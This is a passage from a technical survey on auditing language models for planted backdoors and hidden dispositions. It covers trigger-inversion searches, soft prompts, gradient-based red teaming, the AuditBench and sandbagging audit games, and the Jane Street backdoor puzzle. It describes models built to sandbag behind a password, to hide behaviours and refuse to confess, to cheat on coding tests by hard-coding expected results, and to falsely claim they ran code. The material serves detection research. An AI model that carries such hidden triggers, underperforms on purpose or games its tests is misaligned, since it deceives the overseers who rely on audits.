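*Semantic and Precise Trigger Inversion* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces SemInv, which samples tokens as GBDA does but adds a fluency penalty for triggers that are unlikely as text or that make the surrounding sentence much less likely. In one TrojAI model, the non-word "marven" had a lower loss than the planted trigger, "tale". Adding the penalty moved the search from "marven" to "tale". The penalty helped here because the planted trigger is an ordinary word.

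SemInv then tests how much a candidate's success changes with its position, its length and the original label of the text. Planted triggers often work only under certain conditions, so a large change counts as evidence of a backdoor. Xie and colleagues report that SemInv was between 1.2 and 3.3 per cent more accurate than earlier methods, including PICCOLO and dynamic bound-scaling. This lead is small and depends on how well they ran the older methods. They report 94.2 per cent accuracy for SemInv on the round 6 test set, while Shen, Liu and colleagues had reported 95.4 per cent for dynamic bound-scaling.

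SemInv also recovered more of the planted words than the other methods, but Xie and colleagues describe the accuracy of all of them as limited. A search can thus identify backdoored models with over 90 per cent accuracy while usually failing to reconstruct their triggers. The models were small, averaging between 48 and 87 million parameters, and Xie and colleagues leave large language models to future work.

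### What a successful soft prompt shows

A soft prompt can make a language model produce almost any short string, whether or not anyone planted it. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed one adjustable vector in front of a text. Without changing the model's weights, they optimised the vector until the model predicted the text's tokens with at least 99 per cent accuracy. With Llama 3.1 8B, a single vector was enough for up to 1,568 tokens from a book. It also worked for up to 792 tokens of random words, which the model could not have memorised.

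They measured accuracy with teacher forcing, so free generation might go wrong sooner. But the golden ratio written out in words is far shorter by comparison, and a soft prompt could almost certainly make the original Qwen model that Jane Street customised output it. So finding a soft prompt that produces a fixed string is no evidence of a backdoor.

*Progressive Cramming* (2026) found that the model's attention concentrates on one of these vectors whether it stores 32 tokens or 512, which suggests that the vector sets off a fairly fixed mechanism rather than simply holding a denser version of the text. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) found that soft prompts can steer even untrained networks by changing activations in ways that real tokens cannot.

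A successful search is stronger evidence about the model when the target is a complex behaviour. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) summarises research finding that a soft prompt can teach a model a new task only if the task is similar enough to those it met in training that its weights already contain the necessary mechanisms. If a soft prompt makes a model pursue a hidden objective competently across many situations, the model probably had most of that ability already. This doesn't show that someone planted the objective, or that a user could trigger it by typing.

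Reading a soft prompt by looking up its nearest tokens can be badly misleading. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (*Prompt Waywardness*, 2021) trained soft prompts to do one task while their nearest tokens spelled out something unrelated. They used five classification tasks and 62 texts, including instructions for other tasks. In the sentiment task, accuracy fell only from 92.4 to 91.9 per cent, although the nearest tokens matched the chosen text almost perfectly. An auditor who decoded such a prompt might read an instruction unrelated to its effect. The researchers produced these mismatches deliberately, but note that ordinary soft prompts also tend to decode into seemingly irrelevant tokens. The problem was worse in larger models.

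Changes to activations are even harder to reproduce with text. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that adding a vector to a model's activations almost certainly produces a state that no prompt can reproduce exactly. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space. A prompt could reproduce the changed state only if the added vector moved the activations from one of these points exactly onto another.

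They also tried to reconstruct text from activations in three small models. The method recovered the original prompt from unaltered activations every time, but failed at the first token when they had added the vector. When they took the nearest token at each position anyway, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it normally.

The proof rules out exact matches only. Text might come close enough to have the same effect, or produce the same behaviour through different activations. Mishra and colleagues saw the second possibility in a small Llama model, where prompts containing many examples stopped it refusing requests but moved its activations further from the altered ones. They also tested a Llama 3 model trained to resist tampering with its activations. The one type of prompt they tried never got past its refusals, but altering its activations did so in 91 per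 cent of cases. Because the results can differ so much, they recommend reporting weakness to prompts separately from weakness to altered activations. Someone who can run the model on their own computer can insert embeddings or alter activations, but a user of an ordinary chat service cannot.

### From a soft prompt to a string

An auditor who has a working soft prompt can still use it to look for text. The auditor can take the ten nearest tokens at each position and test every combination, which for five positions means 100,000 strings instead of all $3.4 \times 10^{22}$ possible strings. This fails if the right token isn't among the ten, as happened with GBDA on the "immensity" model. The auditor can also use the best string to start a token-swapping search, which works directly on the loss of real text.

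Another approach is to ask the model what the soft prompt means. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) does this with models that detect objects in pictures. The model describes its soft prompt in words, and the researchers then test the description without the soft prompt. They also have the model write descriptions without access to the soft prompt, to see how much the soft prompt contributed. Trigger search needs the same control, because a model that has information about what the auditor is looking for might suggest a good instruction without drawing on the soft prompt.

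Whichever route the auditor takes, the resulting string still has to pass the usual checks for retokenisation and on held-out prompts.

### Whether failure means more

A soft prompt has more freedom than text, so its failure might seem to be stronger evidence that the model has no backdoor. Any string of $n$ tokens is also a sequence of $n$ embeddings, and a soft prompt could take exactly those values. The best possible soft prompt is therefore at least as good as the best possible string:

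$$\min_{\text{soft prompts of length } n} \mathcal{L} \ \le\ \min_{\text{strings of } n \text{ tokens}} \mathcal{L}$$

If an auditor could prove that no soft prompt of five vectors brings the loss below 2, then no five-token trigger could do so either, at the same position and on the same prompts. A failed token search can't rule out such a trigger, because it tests only a tiny share of the possible strings. Gradient descent on embeddings can also change every position at once, which might help find triggers like Graham and colleagues' multi-word passwords.

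But gradient descent can get stuck, so the best soft prompt it finds may not be the best possible one. The inequality also doesn't cover triggers that are longer than the soft prompt or that work only in another position. The SOS results suggest that moving smoothly between tokens helps less when incomplete triggers have no effect.

The other objection is that a soft prompt rarely fails, even on a clean model. In an invented example, one in ten models has a backdoor, and a soft-prompt search fails on 5 per cent of clean models and 4 per cent of backdoored ones. A failure then lowers the probability of a backdoor only from 10 to 8.2 per cent. If a token search fails on 90 per cent of clean models and 30 per cent of backdoored ones, a failure lowers the probability to 3.6 per cent. The token search gives better evidence here, although it misses far more backdoors, because its result depends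 more on whether the model has a backdoor.

For a fixed payload, the second case is probably closer to reality. Shen, Liu and colleagues found that unrestricted mixtures reached extremely low losses on both clean and backdoored models, and soft prompts have even more freedom. The argument for soft prompts is stronger when the target is a complex behaviour that a clean model could not easily produce, because a failed search might then mean that the model's weights cannot produce that behaviour.

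In either case, an auditor whose soft prompt fails should first run the same search with an unrelated string of similar length as the target. Kuratov and colleagues' results suggest that the search should succeed even for random words, so if it fails again, the likely cause is the optimiser or its settings.

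## Eliciting concealed behaviour that has no fixed trigger

Many audits look for a disposition rather than a secret phrase. A model might flatter its users, deliberately do badly in tests, or pursue a hidden goal. Such behaviour can appear in many ordinary conversations, so there may be no trigger to recover. The search succeeds if the model's response shows the behaviour.

The auditor therefore needs a score $\phi$ that measures the property, such as how flattering an answer is. As with a judge model's score, the gradient can't pass through the choice of each answer token. Researchers first got around this by searching for the answer along with the prompt, or by replacing every chosen token with a mixture of tokens.

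### Optimising the prompt and the answer together

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, introduced a method called ARCA, which solves

$$\max_{x,\,o}\ \phi(x,o)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x)=o$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $o$ is the answer, and $f(x)$ is the model's output when it always picks the most likely next token. In one test, $\phi$ was high when the prompt was in French and the answer was in English. The auditor didn't have to choose the English words in advance.

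The condition $f(x)=o$ has no gradient, so ARCA maximises the answer's probability instead:

$$\max_{x,\,o}\ \phi(x,o)+\lambda\log p_\theta(o\mid x)$$

If the whole answer has a probability above 0.5, so does every token in it, and the model must produce that answer. ARCA changes one token at a time, in the prompt or the answer, until the model produces the answer and the score is high enough.

HotFlip's formula for estimating the effect of a token swap works badly on answer tokens. The gradient at an answer token shows how changing that token would affect later tokens, but not how likely the model is to produce the new token. ARCA gets that probability directly from the model's output, which takes one forward pass for the whole vocabulary. It estimates the effect on later tokens by averaging gradients taken at several random tokens, then tests the best candidates exactly.

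On early language models such as GPT-2, ARCA found French and German prompts that the model continued in English, while AutoPrompt, with the same objective, found none. One of these prompts was "faire affluent lieu versdu", which the model continued with "is of the poor". The prompt is hardly French, but the language score only added up scores for individual tokens, so a string of French-looking words was enough. Jones, Dragan and colleagues kept their scores this simple because, when they tried neural networks that detect toxic text, the search found answers that the networks wrongly classified as toxic.

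### Passing gradients through a classifier

Despite this risk, *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* (Wichers, Denison and Beirami, 2024) uses a neural classifier to steer red teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a model fail. It extends GBDA's noisy mixtures of tokens to the answer. The model reads a mixture at each prompt position, produces a mixture as its first answer token, and reads that mixture before producing the next. A classifier then estimates the probability that the answer is safe. Because no step picks a single token, the gradient can run from the classifier back through the answer to the prompt. The search changes the prompt to lower the safety probability, while the weights of both the model and the classifier stay fixed.

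Wichers and colleagues used six prompt tokens and four answer tokens during the search, then tested the prompts with longer answers and a separate, larger classifier. They compared the method with reinforcement learning, which trains a helper model by rewarding it for prompts that lead to unsafe answers. The table gives the share of 200 prompts that were both unique and successful.

| Method | Judged by the search's own classifier | Separate classifier, reading prompt and answer | Separate classifier, reading the answer only |
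|---|---|---|---|
| Basic gradient search | 71% | 33% | 12% |
| With a penalty for unlikely prompts | 94% | 86% | 62% |
| With the prompt hidden from the search's classifier | 24% | 42% | 57% |
| Helper model | 10% | 11% | 12% |

The basic search did about seven times as well as the helper according to the search's own classifier, but the two tied on the strictest measure. The search sometimes found prompts so offensive that the classifier wrongly flagged harmless answers to them. Hiding the prompt from the classifier removed this shortcut. The search also produced many German prompts, possibly because the classifier was less reliable in German.

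The same thing can happen with any learned score. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) describes a GCG search for the answers that a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, scores highest. Many of the best-scoring answers were ungrammatical. An auditor should therefore check the final candidates with a judge that the search did not use, and read some of the answers.

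### From optimised strings to trained helpers

Later work has relied more on helper models that write readable prompts. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) describes training such helpers to elicit any behaviour the auditor can state in words. This training is difficult when the behaviour is rare. If only one answer in a million shows it, almost every prompt the helper tries gets no reward, so the helper has almost nothing to learn from.

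Transluce, a non-profit research lab, addresses this with a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's answers meet a written description. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, one of its researchers explains that sampling from a second model gives the helper a smoother reward. Transluce's summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* describes using the method on open-weight models, including Llama and Qwen.

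*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, July 2026) documents more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models. The researchers used a white-box method that evolves prompts towards a behaviour and a black-box method that generates and tests prompts in bulk. One model replied in Russian to an English question about a moral dilemma. Some behaviours appeared in 1 per cent of answers and others in nearly all of them.

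The judge was a language model following a list of yes-or-no questions, and the searches exploited gaps in the list. With an early version of the list, the judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as recommending self-harm. People reviewed the answers the searches had found, and a language model revised the questions until the judge consistently agreed with the reviewers.

### The worst case and the average case

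Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model's answer to prompt $x$ shows the behaviour, and let the loss be $-\log p(x)$. For a set $X$ of allowed prompts, the worst-case loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{worst}}(X)=\min_{x\in X}\big[-\log p(x)\big]$$

Trigger search takes a minimum because a low loss means that the behaviour appears. Average-case testing instead estimates $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[p(x)]$, where $\mathcal{D}$ describes how often the model will receive each prompt. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) provides a tool for average-case testing that measures how often and how severely a named behaviour appears in automatically generated scenarios.

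The average rate can be close to zero even when the worst-case loss shows that some prompts bring out the behaviour most of the time. Suppose $X$ contains a million equally common prompts, and ten of them bring out the behaviour 90 per cent of the time while the others never do. The average rate is 0.0009 per cent, and a test of 1,000 random prompts has less than a 1 per cent chance of bringing out the behaviour even once. The worst-case loss is about 0.11, which corresponds to the 90 per cent rate on those ten prompts.

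The worst case depends heavily on what $X$ contains. If $X$ includes every string of 20 tokens, the worst case may be a jumble that no user would type. A fluency penalty moves the search towards more natural prompts, while allowing changes to activations moves it beyond anything a user could type. A robustness audit therefore needs to state its scope. A search also shows only that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst behaviour it found. Jones, Dragan and colleagues left open the problem of certifying that a failure doesn't exist.

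Between these two lies the worst prompt that a model is likely to meet in a given amount of use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the worst-query risk as the largest $p(x_i)$ among $n$ prompts drawn from $\mathcal{D}$. They also define the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of the $n$ answers shows the behaviour:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-p(x_i)\big)$$

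If every prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of bringing out the behaviour, a million prompts give a 63 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

They forecast these risks by measuring $p(x)$ on a few hundred prompts, fitting a curve to the ten highest values and extending it to much larger numbers of prompts. In tests on up to 90,000 prompts, the forecast of the worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as real use. An auditor can use it to anticipate an unusually effective version of a prompt they have sampled, but not a password that makes the model behave completely differently.

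Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, estimate how often a model shows a rare behaviour using a version of the model that has had less safety training. They blend the two models' next-token scores in different proportions, measure the behaviour in the blends where it is common, and extrapolate to the safer model. This takes about a thirtieth as many sampled answers as waiting for the behaviour to appear.

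### White-box and black-box tools on AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compare ways of finding concealed dispositions in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, promoting itself or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained two models on example conversations and two on invented documents describing it. They then trained all the models not to confess, using a milder and a stronger method.

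The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the suspect model, and in each test it gets at most one other tool. It then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeds if any guess is right. Each result is an average over 16 audits per model.

Five of the tools were white-box. Two of these steered the model by adding a vector to its activations, to push it towards honesty or towards the kind of answer that begins with a confession. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into features with readable labels. The logit lens turns activations from a middle layer into guesses about the next token, and activation oracles are language models trained to describe activations in words. Some of these tools needed gradients for training, but none used a gradient to search for an input, so AuditBench provides no direct evidence of how well gradient-based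 search would work.

Three black-box tools did best. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer, user sampling makes the model write the user's message, and text completion makes it continue plain text outside the chat format. Each had a basic version and one in which a helper model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
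| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| No additional tool | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best white-box tool reached 44 per cent. White-box tools helped most on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the milder training against confession. On these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training against confession, they did worse on average than chat alone.

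The helper accounts for much of the black-box tools' lead. Without it, the three tools were no better than chat, partly because the agent used them badly. In two thirds of the audits where text completion was available, the agent never used it. The helper added variety that the agent did not produce by itself. Text completion also suited the models trained on documents, which tended to reproduce their training text. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and with the stronger method, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

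The white-box tools had no such helper. The autoencoders, logit lens and oracles always returned results for the same 50 prompts, so the agent could not use them to test a new situation. This is probably one reason no white-box tool helped to find the behaviour of giving only praise to researchers from Anthropic. User sampling with a helper found it in 15 of 16 audits on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

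Honesty steering often made models confess to misbehaviour they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. The agent also sometimes failed to use accurate evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code, the autoencoders returned features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

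The results are therefore stronger evidence for using varied prompts than against using access to weights. They also come from a single base model, and the researchers deliberately trained the behaviours into it, which may make them easier to find than behaviours that arise on their own.

Developers use white-box tools in real audits. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that tools that translate activations into text are common in pre-release audits. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used them to find cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned. These tools can show what a model is computing on a given prompt, but someone still has to choose the prompt.

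### Training the model instead of searching for a prompt

A model that deliberately underperforms, or sandbags, is hiding an ability, so the auditor reverses the usual search and looks for an input that improves the model's answers. But a prompt can also improve answers by giving useful hints. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made some models underperform unless the prompt contained a password, and required that the password give no help with the task.

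One team prepared five models, and a second team of auditors tried to identify which were sandbagging. In the first phase, the auditors were not allowed to use gradients or train the models, and they classified one of the five correctly. In the second phase, they could train the models and classified two correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored full performance in every sandbagging model. But it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Neither phase included a gradient-based search for the password.

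Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use training to look for behaviours rather than abilities. They train the suspect model on obvious examples of a behaviour, but update only a random 3 to 25 per cent of the trainable weights. They reason that a model that already has the behaviour in some situations should need only a small change to show it everywhere. This method uses gradients to change the weights instead of the input.

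Every few training steps, a judge model scores how strongly the behaviour appears in answers to new prompts. If $e_p$ is the final score after training a fraction $p$ of the weights, and $e_1$ is the score after training all of them, the result is

$$R=\frac{e_p}{e_1}$$

A high $R$ is evidence only when compared with the $R$ for a model that lacks the behaviour, or for other behaviours in the same model. The fraction of weights used also matters, because neither model learns if it is too small and both learn if it is too large.

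Kane and colleagues first tested this on five small models that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers. Ten kinds of prompt designed to expose the behaviour failed to distinguish these models from clean ones, but training 5 per cent of the weights distinguished all five from their clean counterparts. When they compared behaviours within each model, the method identified the concealed one in four of the five. It failed on laziness, which none of the models learned well from partial training.

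They also separated seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen model, even though the training examples were merely related to the hidden behaviours. For the model sceptical of AI regulation, for instance, the examples argued for releasing powerful AI quickly. But they chose these seven partly because their behaviours were easy to distinguish from the original model's.

A test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B used a behaviour that nobody had planted. Using prompt search, Chowdhury and colleagues had found that the model sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, but they had found no prompts that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5 per cent of the weights trained, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. The two methods agreed, but the comparison covered only three behaviours in one model.

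Limited-parameter fine-tuning doesn't require searching for a prompt, but the auditor has to know what behaviour to look for and provide examples of it. The method also doesn't show when the behaviour would appear in normal use. Kane and colleagues did not measure how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm, and did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit.

Shenoy and colleagues developed introspection adapters, which don't require the auditor to name the behaviour. They train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on hundreds of models with known behaviours so that each model describes its own. They then attach it to a new model built on the same base. The AuditBench agent succeeded 59 per cent of the time with this tool. Shenoy and colleagues give 53 per cent for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0 per cent for text completion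 with a helper, so the lead may be only about one point.

When an adapter was attached to two sandbagging models from Taylor and colleagues' project, 33.0 per cent of their answers described sandbagging, compared with 15.8 per cent for similar models that were not sandbagging. The answers did not identify the specific tasks on which the models underperformed. In another model, trained to exploit flaws in a reward model, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 related habits but never the goal behind them.

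### Whether readable and optimised prompts find different failures

Despite AuditBench's black-box results, optimised prompts may still be worth having because they may cover failures that a helper model would miss. Wichers and colleagues recommend using both methods for this reason, and some of their results support this. On a model with additional safety training, about 20 per cent of prompts from basic gradient search still succeeded, compared with at most 1 per cent of the helper's. On the original model, doubling the number of helper prompts raised successes only from 22 to 24, because most of the new prompts repeated old ones.

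The prompts looked different. Two raters gave the helper's prompts 5 out of 5 for coherence and gave those from the best-performing gradient method 2.3. But prompts with different wording can expose the same weakness, and Wichers and colleagues did not count how many kinds of failure one method found and the other missed. Some of the gradient method's apparent successes were probably classifier errors, and helper models have improved greatly since 2024.

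Any additional coverage may not come from the gradients either. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), GCG did about as well on one Qwen model when it chose replacement tokens at random as when gradients guided the choice.

AuditBench provides better evidence that methods can complement each other, but not for this pair. Giving the agent transcripts from Petri, an automated tester, lowered its overall success rate to 30.9 per cent. Yet the transcripts helped it identify a habit of giving in to mistaken users, which it found in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 using chat alone. It identified a model's strong concern about animal welfare less often with the transcripts (37 audits) than with chat alone (60). Petri and chat both use readable prompts. On one model, sparse autoencoders raised the detection of scepticism about AI regulation from 1 to 8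 of 16 audits, but prefilling with a helper found it in 15.

There is also reason to expect optimised strings to do worse on dispositions than on planted phrases. Many dispositions depend on a situation, such as who the user is or whether anyone is checking, and a jumble of tokens may not describe one. For example, Graham and colleagues' search for wrong answers never produced anything like the audit log that triggered those answers. A helper can describe such situations easily, but it has to come up with them first. To test the reply directly, researchers could add a gradient-based search to the AuditBench agent's tools, give it the same computing budget as helper-written prompts, and count the behaviours it finds that those prompts miss.

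## Telling a planted trigger from an accidental one

A search for an input that produces a particular output often succeeds even on a clean model, where it finds an accidental trigger, one that works although nobody planted it. Some accidental triggers exploit shortcuts that the model learned from clean data, such as treating grass as a sign that a picture shows a cow. Others look like nothing in the training data but still push the model's calculations towards the target. The search can't distinguish either kind from a planted trigger, because its loss measures only how close the model comes to the target behaviour.

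### Accidental triggers in clean models

Reese and colleagues came to call these weaknesses in image and text classifiers "natural vulnerabilities" instead of "natural trojans", because "trojan" implies that someone tampered with the model.

They began with clean models that looked backdoored. In each of twelve TrojAI rounds, they took every team's best detector and picked out the clean models that at least half of the detectors wrongly flagged. These made up 4 to 14 per cent of the clean models in nine rounds and 1 to 3 per cent in the other three. Overall, they picked out 126 of 1,730 models, or about 7 per cent.

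These models might contain real accidental triggers, or the detectors might share a weakness. To look for a cause, the researchers compared the flagged models' settings with those of random groups of clean models. The flagged models tended to have had stronger adversarial training, which uses deliberately distorted inputs to make a model more robust. In Round 5, half of them were trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 in use. But neither pattern held in every round, and many clean models with the same settings caused no false alarms. The comparison also didn't establish whether the flagged models had accidental triggers.

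A second experiment searched directly for such triggers in the traffic-sign classifiers from Round 11. Some of the planted triggers in this round were small coloured polygons on the sign. The researchers optimised patches of three sizes on clean and backdoored models, placing them either on the sign or in the background. Large patches worked on nearly every model. A 48 by 48 pixel background patch in a 256 by 256 picture could act as the main sign. Background patches of 16 by 16 pixels usually worked less than 20 per cent of the time.

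Small patches on the sign give the most useful comparison, because they resemble the planted polygons. Only backdoored models produced the highest success rates with these patches, often because the search had rediscovered the backdoor. In backdoored models, some patches worked on more than 80 per cent of images. When the original label had a planted trigger, 73 per cent of these patches led to the same wrong label as that trigger.

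When the researchers removed every patch that shared an original or target label with a planted trigger, the clean and backdoored models gave similar results. None of the remaining small patches on the sign worked more than 80 per cent of the time, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time. (The chapter's conclusion appears to state the reverse, probably because a "not" is missing from the sentence.)

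A success rate close to 100 per cent was therefore good evidence of a planted trigger, but only for small patches in this round. The cut-off doesn't carry over to text, where Wallace and colleagues changed nearly all of an untampered model's answers of one kind by adding a single word. Round 11 also had the fewest false alarms, with only one of its 108 clean models wrongly flagged by half of the detectors. The patch experiment therefore can't explain why 36 of 252 clean models were wrongly flagged that often in Round 5.

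The researchers also tested whether covering part of the sign was enough, using patches that showed plain black, random noise or a sign that the model had never seen. At the smallest size, noise and unfamiliar signs almost always worked less than 10 per cent of the time. Black patches sometimes did better, but optimised patches always did best. An auditor can run the same test on a candidate patch. If plain black works equally well, the patch may only be hiding something that the model needs.

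Accidental triggers can also be ordinary features of a scene. In another experiment, Reese and colleagues trained a model to recognise about 60 kinds of site in satellite pictures. They then compared its error rates on pictures of the same kind of site that differed in one attribute, such as the time of day. They used the score

$$S=\frac{p-p'}{\sqrt{p^{*}(1-p^{*})\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

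where $p$ and $p'$ are the error rates in the two groups, $n$ and $n'$ are the numbers of pictures, and $p^{*}$ is the error rate for both groups together. For example, error rates of 40 and 20 per cent in two groups of 100 pictures give a score of about 3.1.

For military facilities, pictures taken between 8 and 9 o'clock differed from the rest by an absolute score of 14.3. The researchers chose this hour because it was the most extreme of nearly 300 time windows, but even among that many, chance would rarely produce a score much above 3. The difference is probably real, although the hour might not be its cause. The method assumes that the time of day is unrelated to other attributes, but certain places might appear more often in pictures taken at certain hours. Reese and colleagues left open whether models with high scores also cause more false alarms.

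There is much less evidence for language models. Reese and colleagues describe research on natural trojans in them as scarce, and their own experiments used only planted triggers: "thick" in one Gemma model and "seriously" in another. They measured how much attention later tokens gave to each word, and each model gave more attention to its own trigger than a clean model or the other backdoored model did. This comparison might help to judge a candidate trigger, but it used only five prompts per trigger and didn't test accidental triggers, which might attract just as much attention. The experiments also didn't estimate how common accidental triggers are in language models.

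### Checks on a candidate

A high success rate isn't enough to show that a candidate trigger was planted, so an auditor has to test other explanations for why it works. In the table below, a sibling model is another model that the same developer customised from the same original.

| Check | What it can rule out | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Try the candidate on held-out prompts | It works only in the contexts used for the search | An accidental trigger that works in many contexts |
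| Run the same search on the clean original | The payload is equally easy to get from the original | A side effect of the customisation |
| Search for the same payload on a sibling | The effect comes from changes that both models share | A side effect that only one model has |
| Delete tokens one at a time | A suggestive word in the string is just filler | An accidental trigger, which also depends on some of its tokens |
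| Compare with a method that doesn't search inputs | The result is a quirk of the search | An error that affects both methods |

Testing the finished string on the clean original isn't enough, because the search adapted the string to the suspect model's weights, and it may fail on another model even if neither has a backdoor. The auditor should run the whole search on both models, with the same settings and number of restarts. If the two models were equally easy to search, the chance that every one of five runs on the suspect model would end with a lower loss than all five runs on the original is 1 in 252.

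*Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025) tested comparisons of this kind as a game. One team trained two similar image classifiers, one of them on data that contained a hidden harmful behaviour, and another team had to identify the compromised model. Methods based on adversarial attacks always identified it when the first team gave hints, while other methods had mixed results. But the second team knew that exactly one of the models was compromised. An auditor who finds a difference between a customised model and its original doesn't know that, and the difference may have a harmless cause.

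Deleting tokens shows which parts of the string matter. If $t_{-i}$ is the string without its token $i$, the importance of that token is

$$I_i = \mathcal{L}(t_{-i}) - \mathcal{L}(t)$$

Suppose the string "pi memory position" has a loss of 0.02. If the loss rises to 3.1 when "pi" is deleted but stays below 0.1 when either of the other words is deleted, the low loss depends almost entirely on "pi". The test can mislead when a string contains the same clue twice. If it includes both "pi" and "π", deleting either one may change little, so the auditor should also try deleting pairs of tokens. Deleting a token also moves the later tokens forward. Replacing it with a neutral token avoids this. A token that proves unnecessary may still belong to the planted trigger, because part of a trigger is sometimes enough to set off a backdoor.

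### The warm-up model in Jane Street's puzzle

Jane Street's puzzle, which opened in February 2026, shows how these checks work when the auditors know neither the triggers nor the payloads. The warm-up was the pi model, which has 7 billion parameters. The main puzzle consisted of three customised versions of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters each.

In *Warmup task*, the entrant fremko first tried to find the trigger by measuring how differently the warm-up model and the original Qwen processed each token in the vocabulary. No token stood out. To interpret this result, fremko planted three triggers in another copy of Qwen and repeated the test. The two single-token triggers ranked in the top 0.3 per cent, but the third, a nonsense phrase of 11 tokens, was indistinguishable from ordinary tokens. This led fremko to conclude, correctly, that the warm-up model's trigger had several tokens.

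Others looked for the payload first, by exaggerating the changes that the customisation had made to the weights:

$$W(\alpha)=W_{\text{original}}+\alpha\,(W_{\text{suspect}}-W_{\text{original}})$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the original model and setting it to 1 gives the suspect. Values above 1 amplify the difference between the two models, which can reveal a payload because training a backdoor may also make the payload slightly more likely when the trigger is absent.

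Suppose that in the original model, the usual first token is 55 times as likely as the payload's first token, and that customisation multiplies the payload token's relative probability by 2.7 even without the trigger. The usual token is then still about 20 times as likely, so the payload rarely appears. If amplifying the difference between the two models fivefold applies that factor five times, the payload token becomes about 2.6 times as likely as the usual one. Real networks don't respond this regularly, and too much amplification breaks them.

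*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how two solvers ran the amplified model on empty prompts. At an $\alpha$ of about 5 it consistently output the golden ratio, and at 10 it produced mostly gibberish. To confirm the payload, they compared the unamplified model's next-token probabilities with the original's and repeatedly chose tokens that were more probable under the unamplified model. After about 100 tokens, several of the highest-scoring sequences contained the golden ratio.

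Amplification also brings out side effects. Another participant in fremko's discussion thread found that at an $\alpha$ of about 2 the model claimed to be Claude, made by Anthropic. The greeting "Hello Claude" produced this claim even without amplification, whereas the original model replied that it was Qwen. A short phrase therefore set off behaviour that the clean original did not show, but this was not the planted backdoor. A likelier explanation, which fremko suggested, is that the customisation used text written by Claude.

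With the golden ratio as the target, GCG returned the strings containing "pi" described earlier. The word "pi" is stronger evidence than the low loss. The target mentioned only the golden ratio and the search started from random tokens, so "pi" appeared because the model associated the two. A clean model might also associate two famous constants, so the result needs to be compared with the original Qwen. The two solvers don't report running GCG for the golden ratio on that model, but *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes a simpler check, in which the original Qwen declined the request for a hundred million digits of pi that had set off the backdoor in the warm-up model.

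The search had come recognisably close to the planted digits of pi. About 15 of roughly 100 entrants found the warm-up backdoor.

### Candidates for the large models

The two solvers then applied the same approach to the large models. Amplifying all the changed weights produced encyclopaedia-like text in several languages, with no obvious payload. When they instead amplified only two of the three kinds of changed weights, by a factor of ten, model 3 produced the token "REF" in 40 per cent of its outputs, often in long repetitions. The same procedure suggested "ODE" for model 1 and "Secret" for model 2. The solvers guessed that the payload was endless repetition of these words, and GCG found strings that produced it.

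In one control, searching for one model's payload on a different model did not lower the loss as far. In a second, searches on the original DeepSeek-V3 found no reliable triggers for the payloads. The whole procedure also found no coherent payload in an ordinary Qwen chat model or its base model.

Jane Street announced the results on 12 May 2026. According to tushard, the trigger for model 1 was a starting board for the Game of Life, a grid in which simple rules decide which cells live or die at each step, and the payload was to work out the next board. Three people fully identified this backdoor, but nobody fully identified the ones in models 2 and 3. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) gives the same account and withdraws an earlier claim to have solved all three models.

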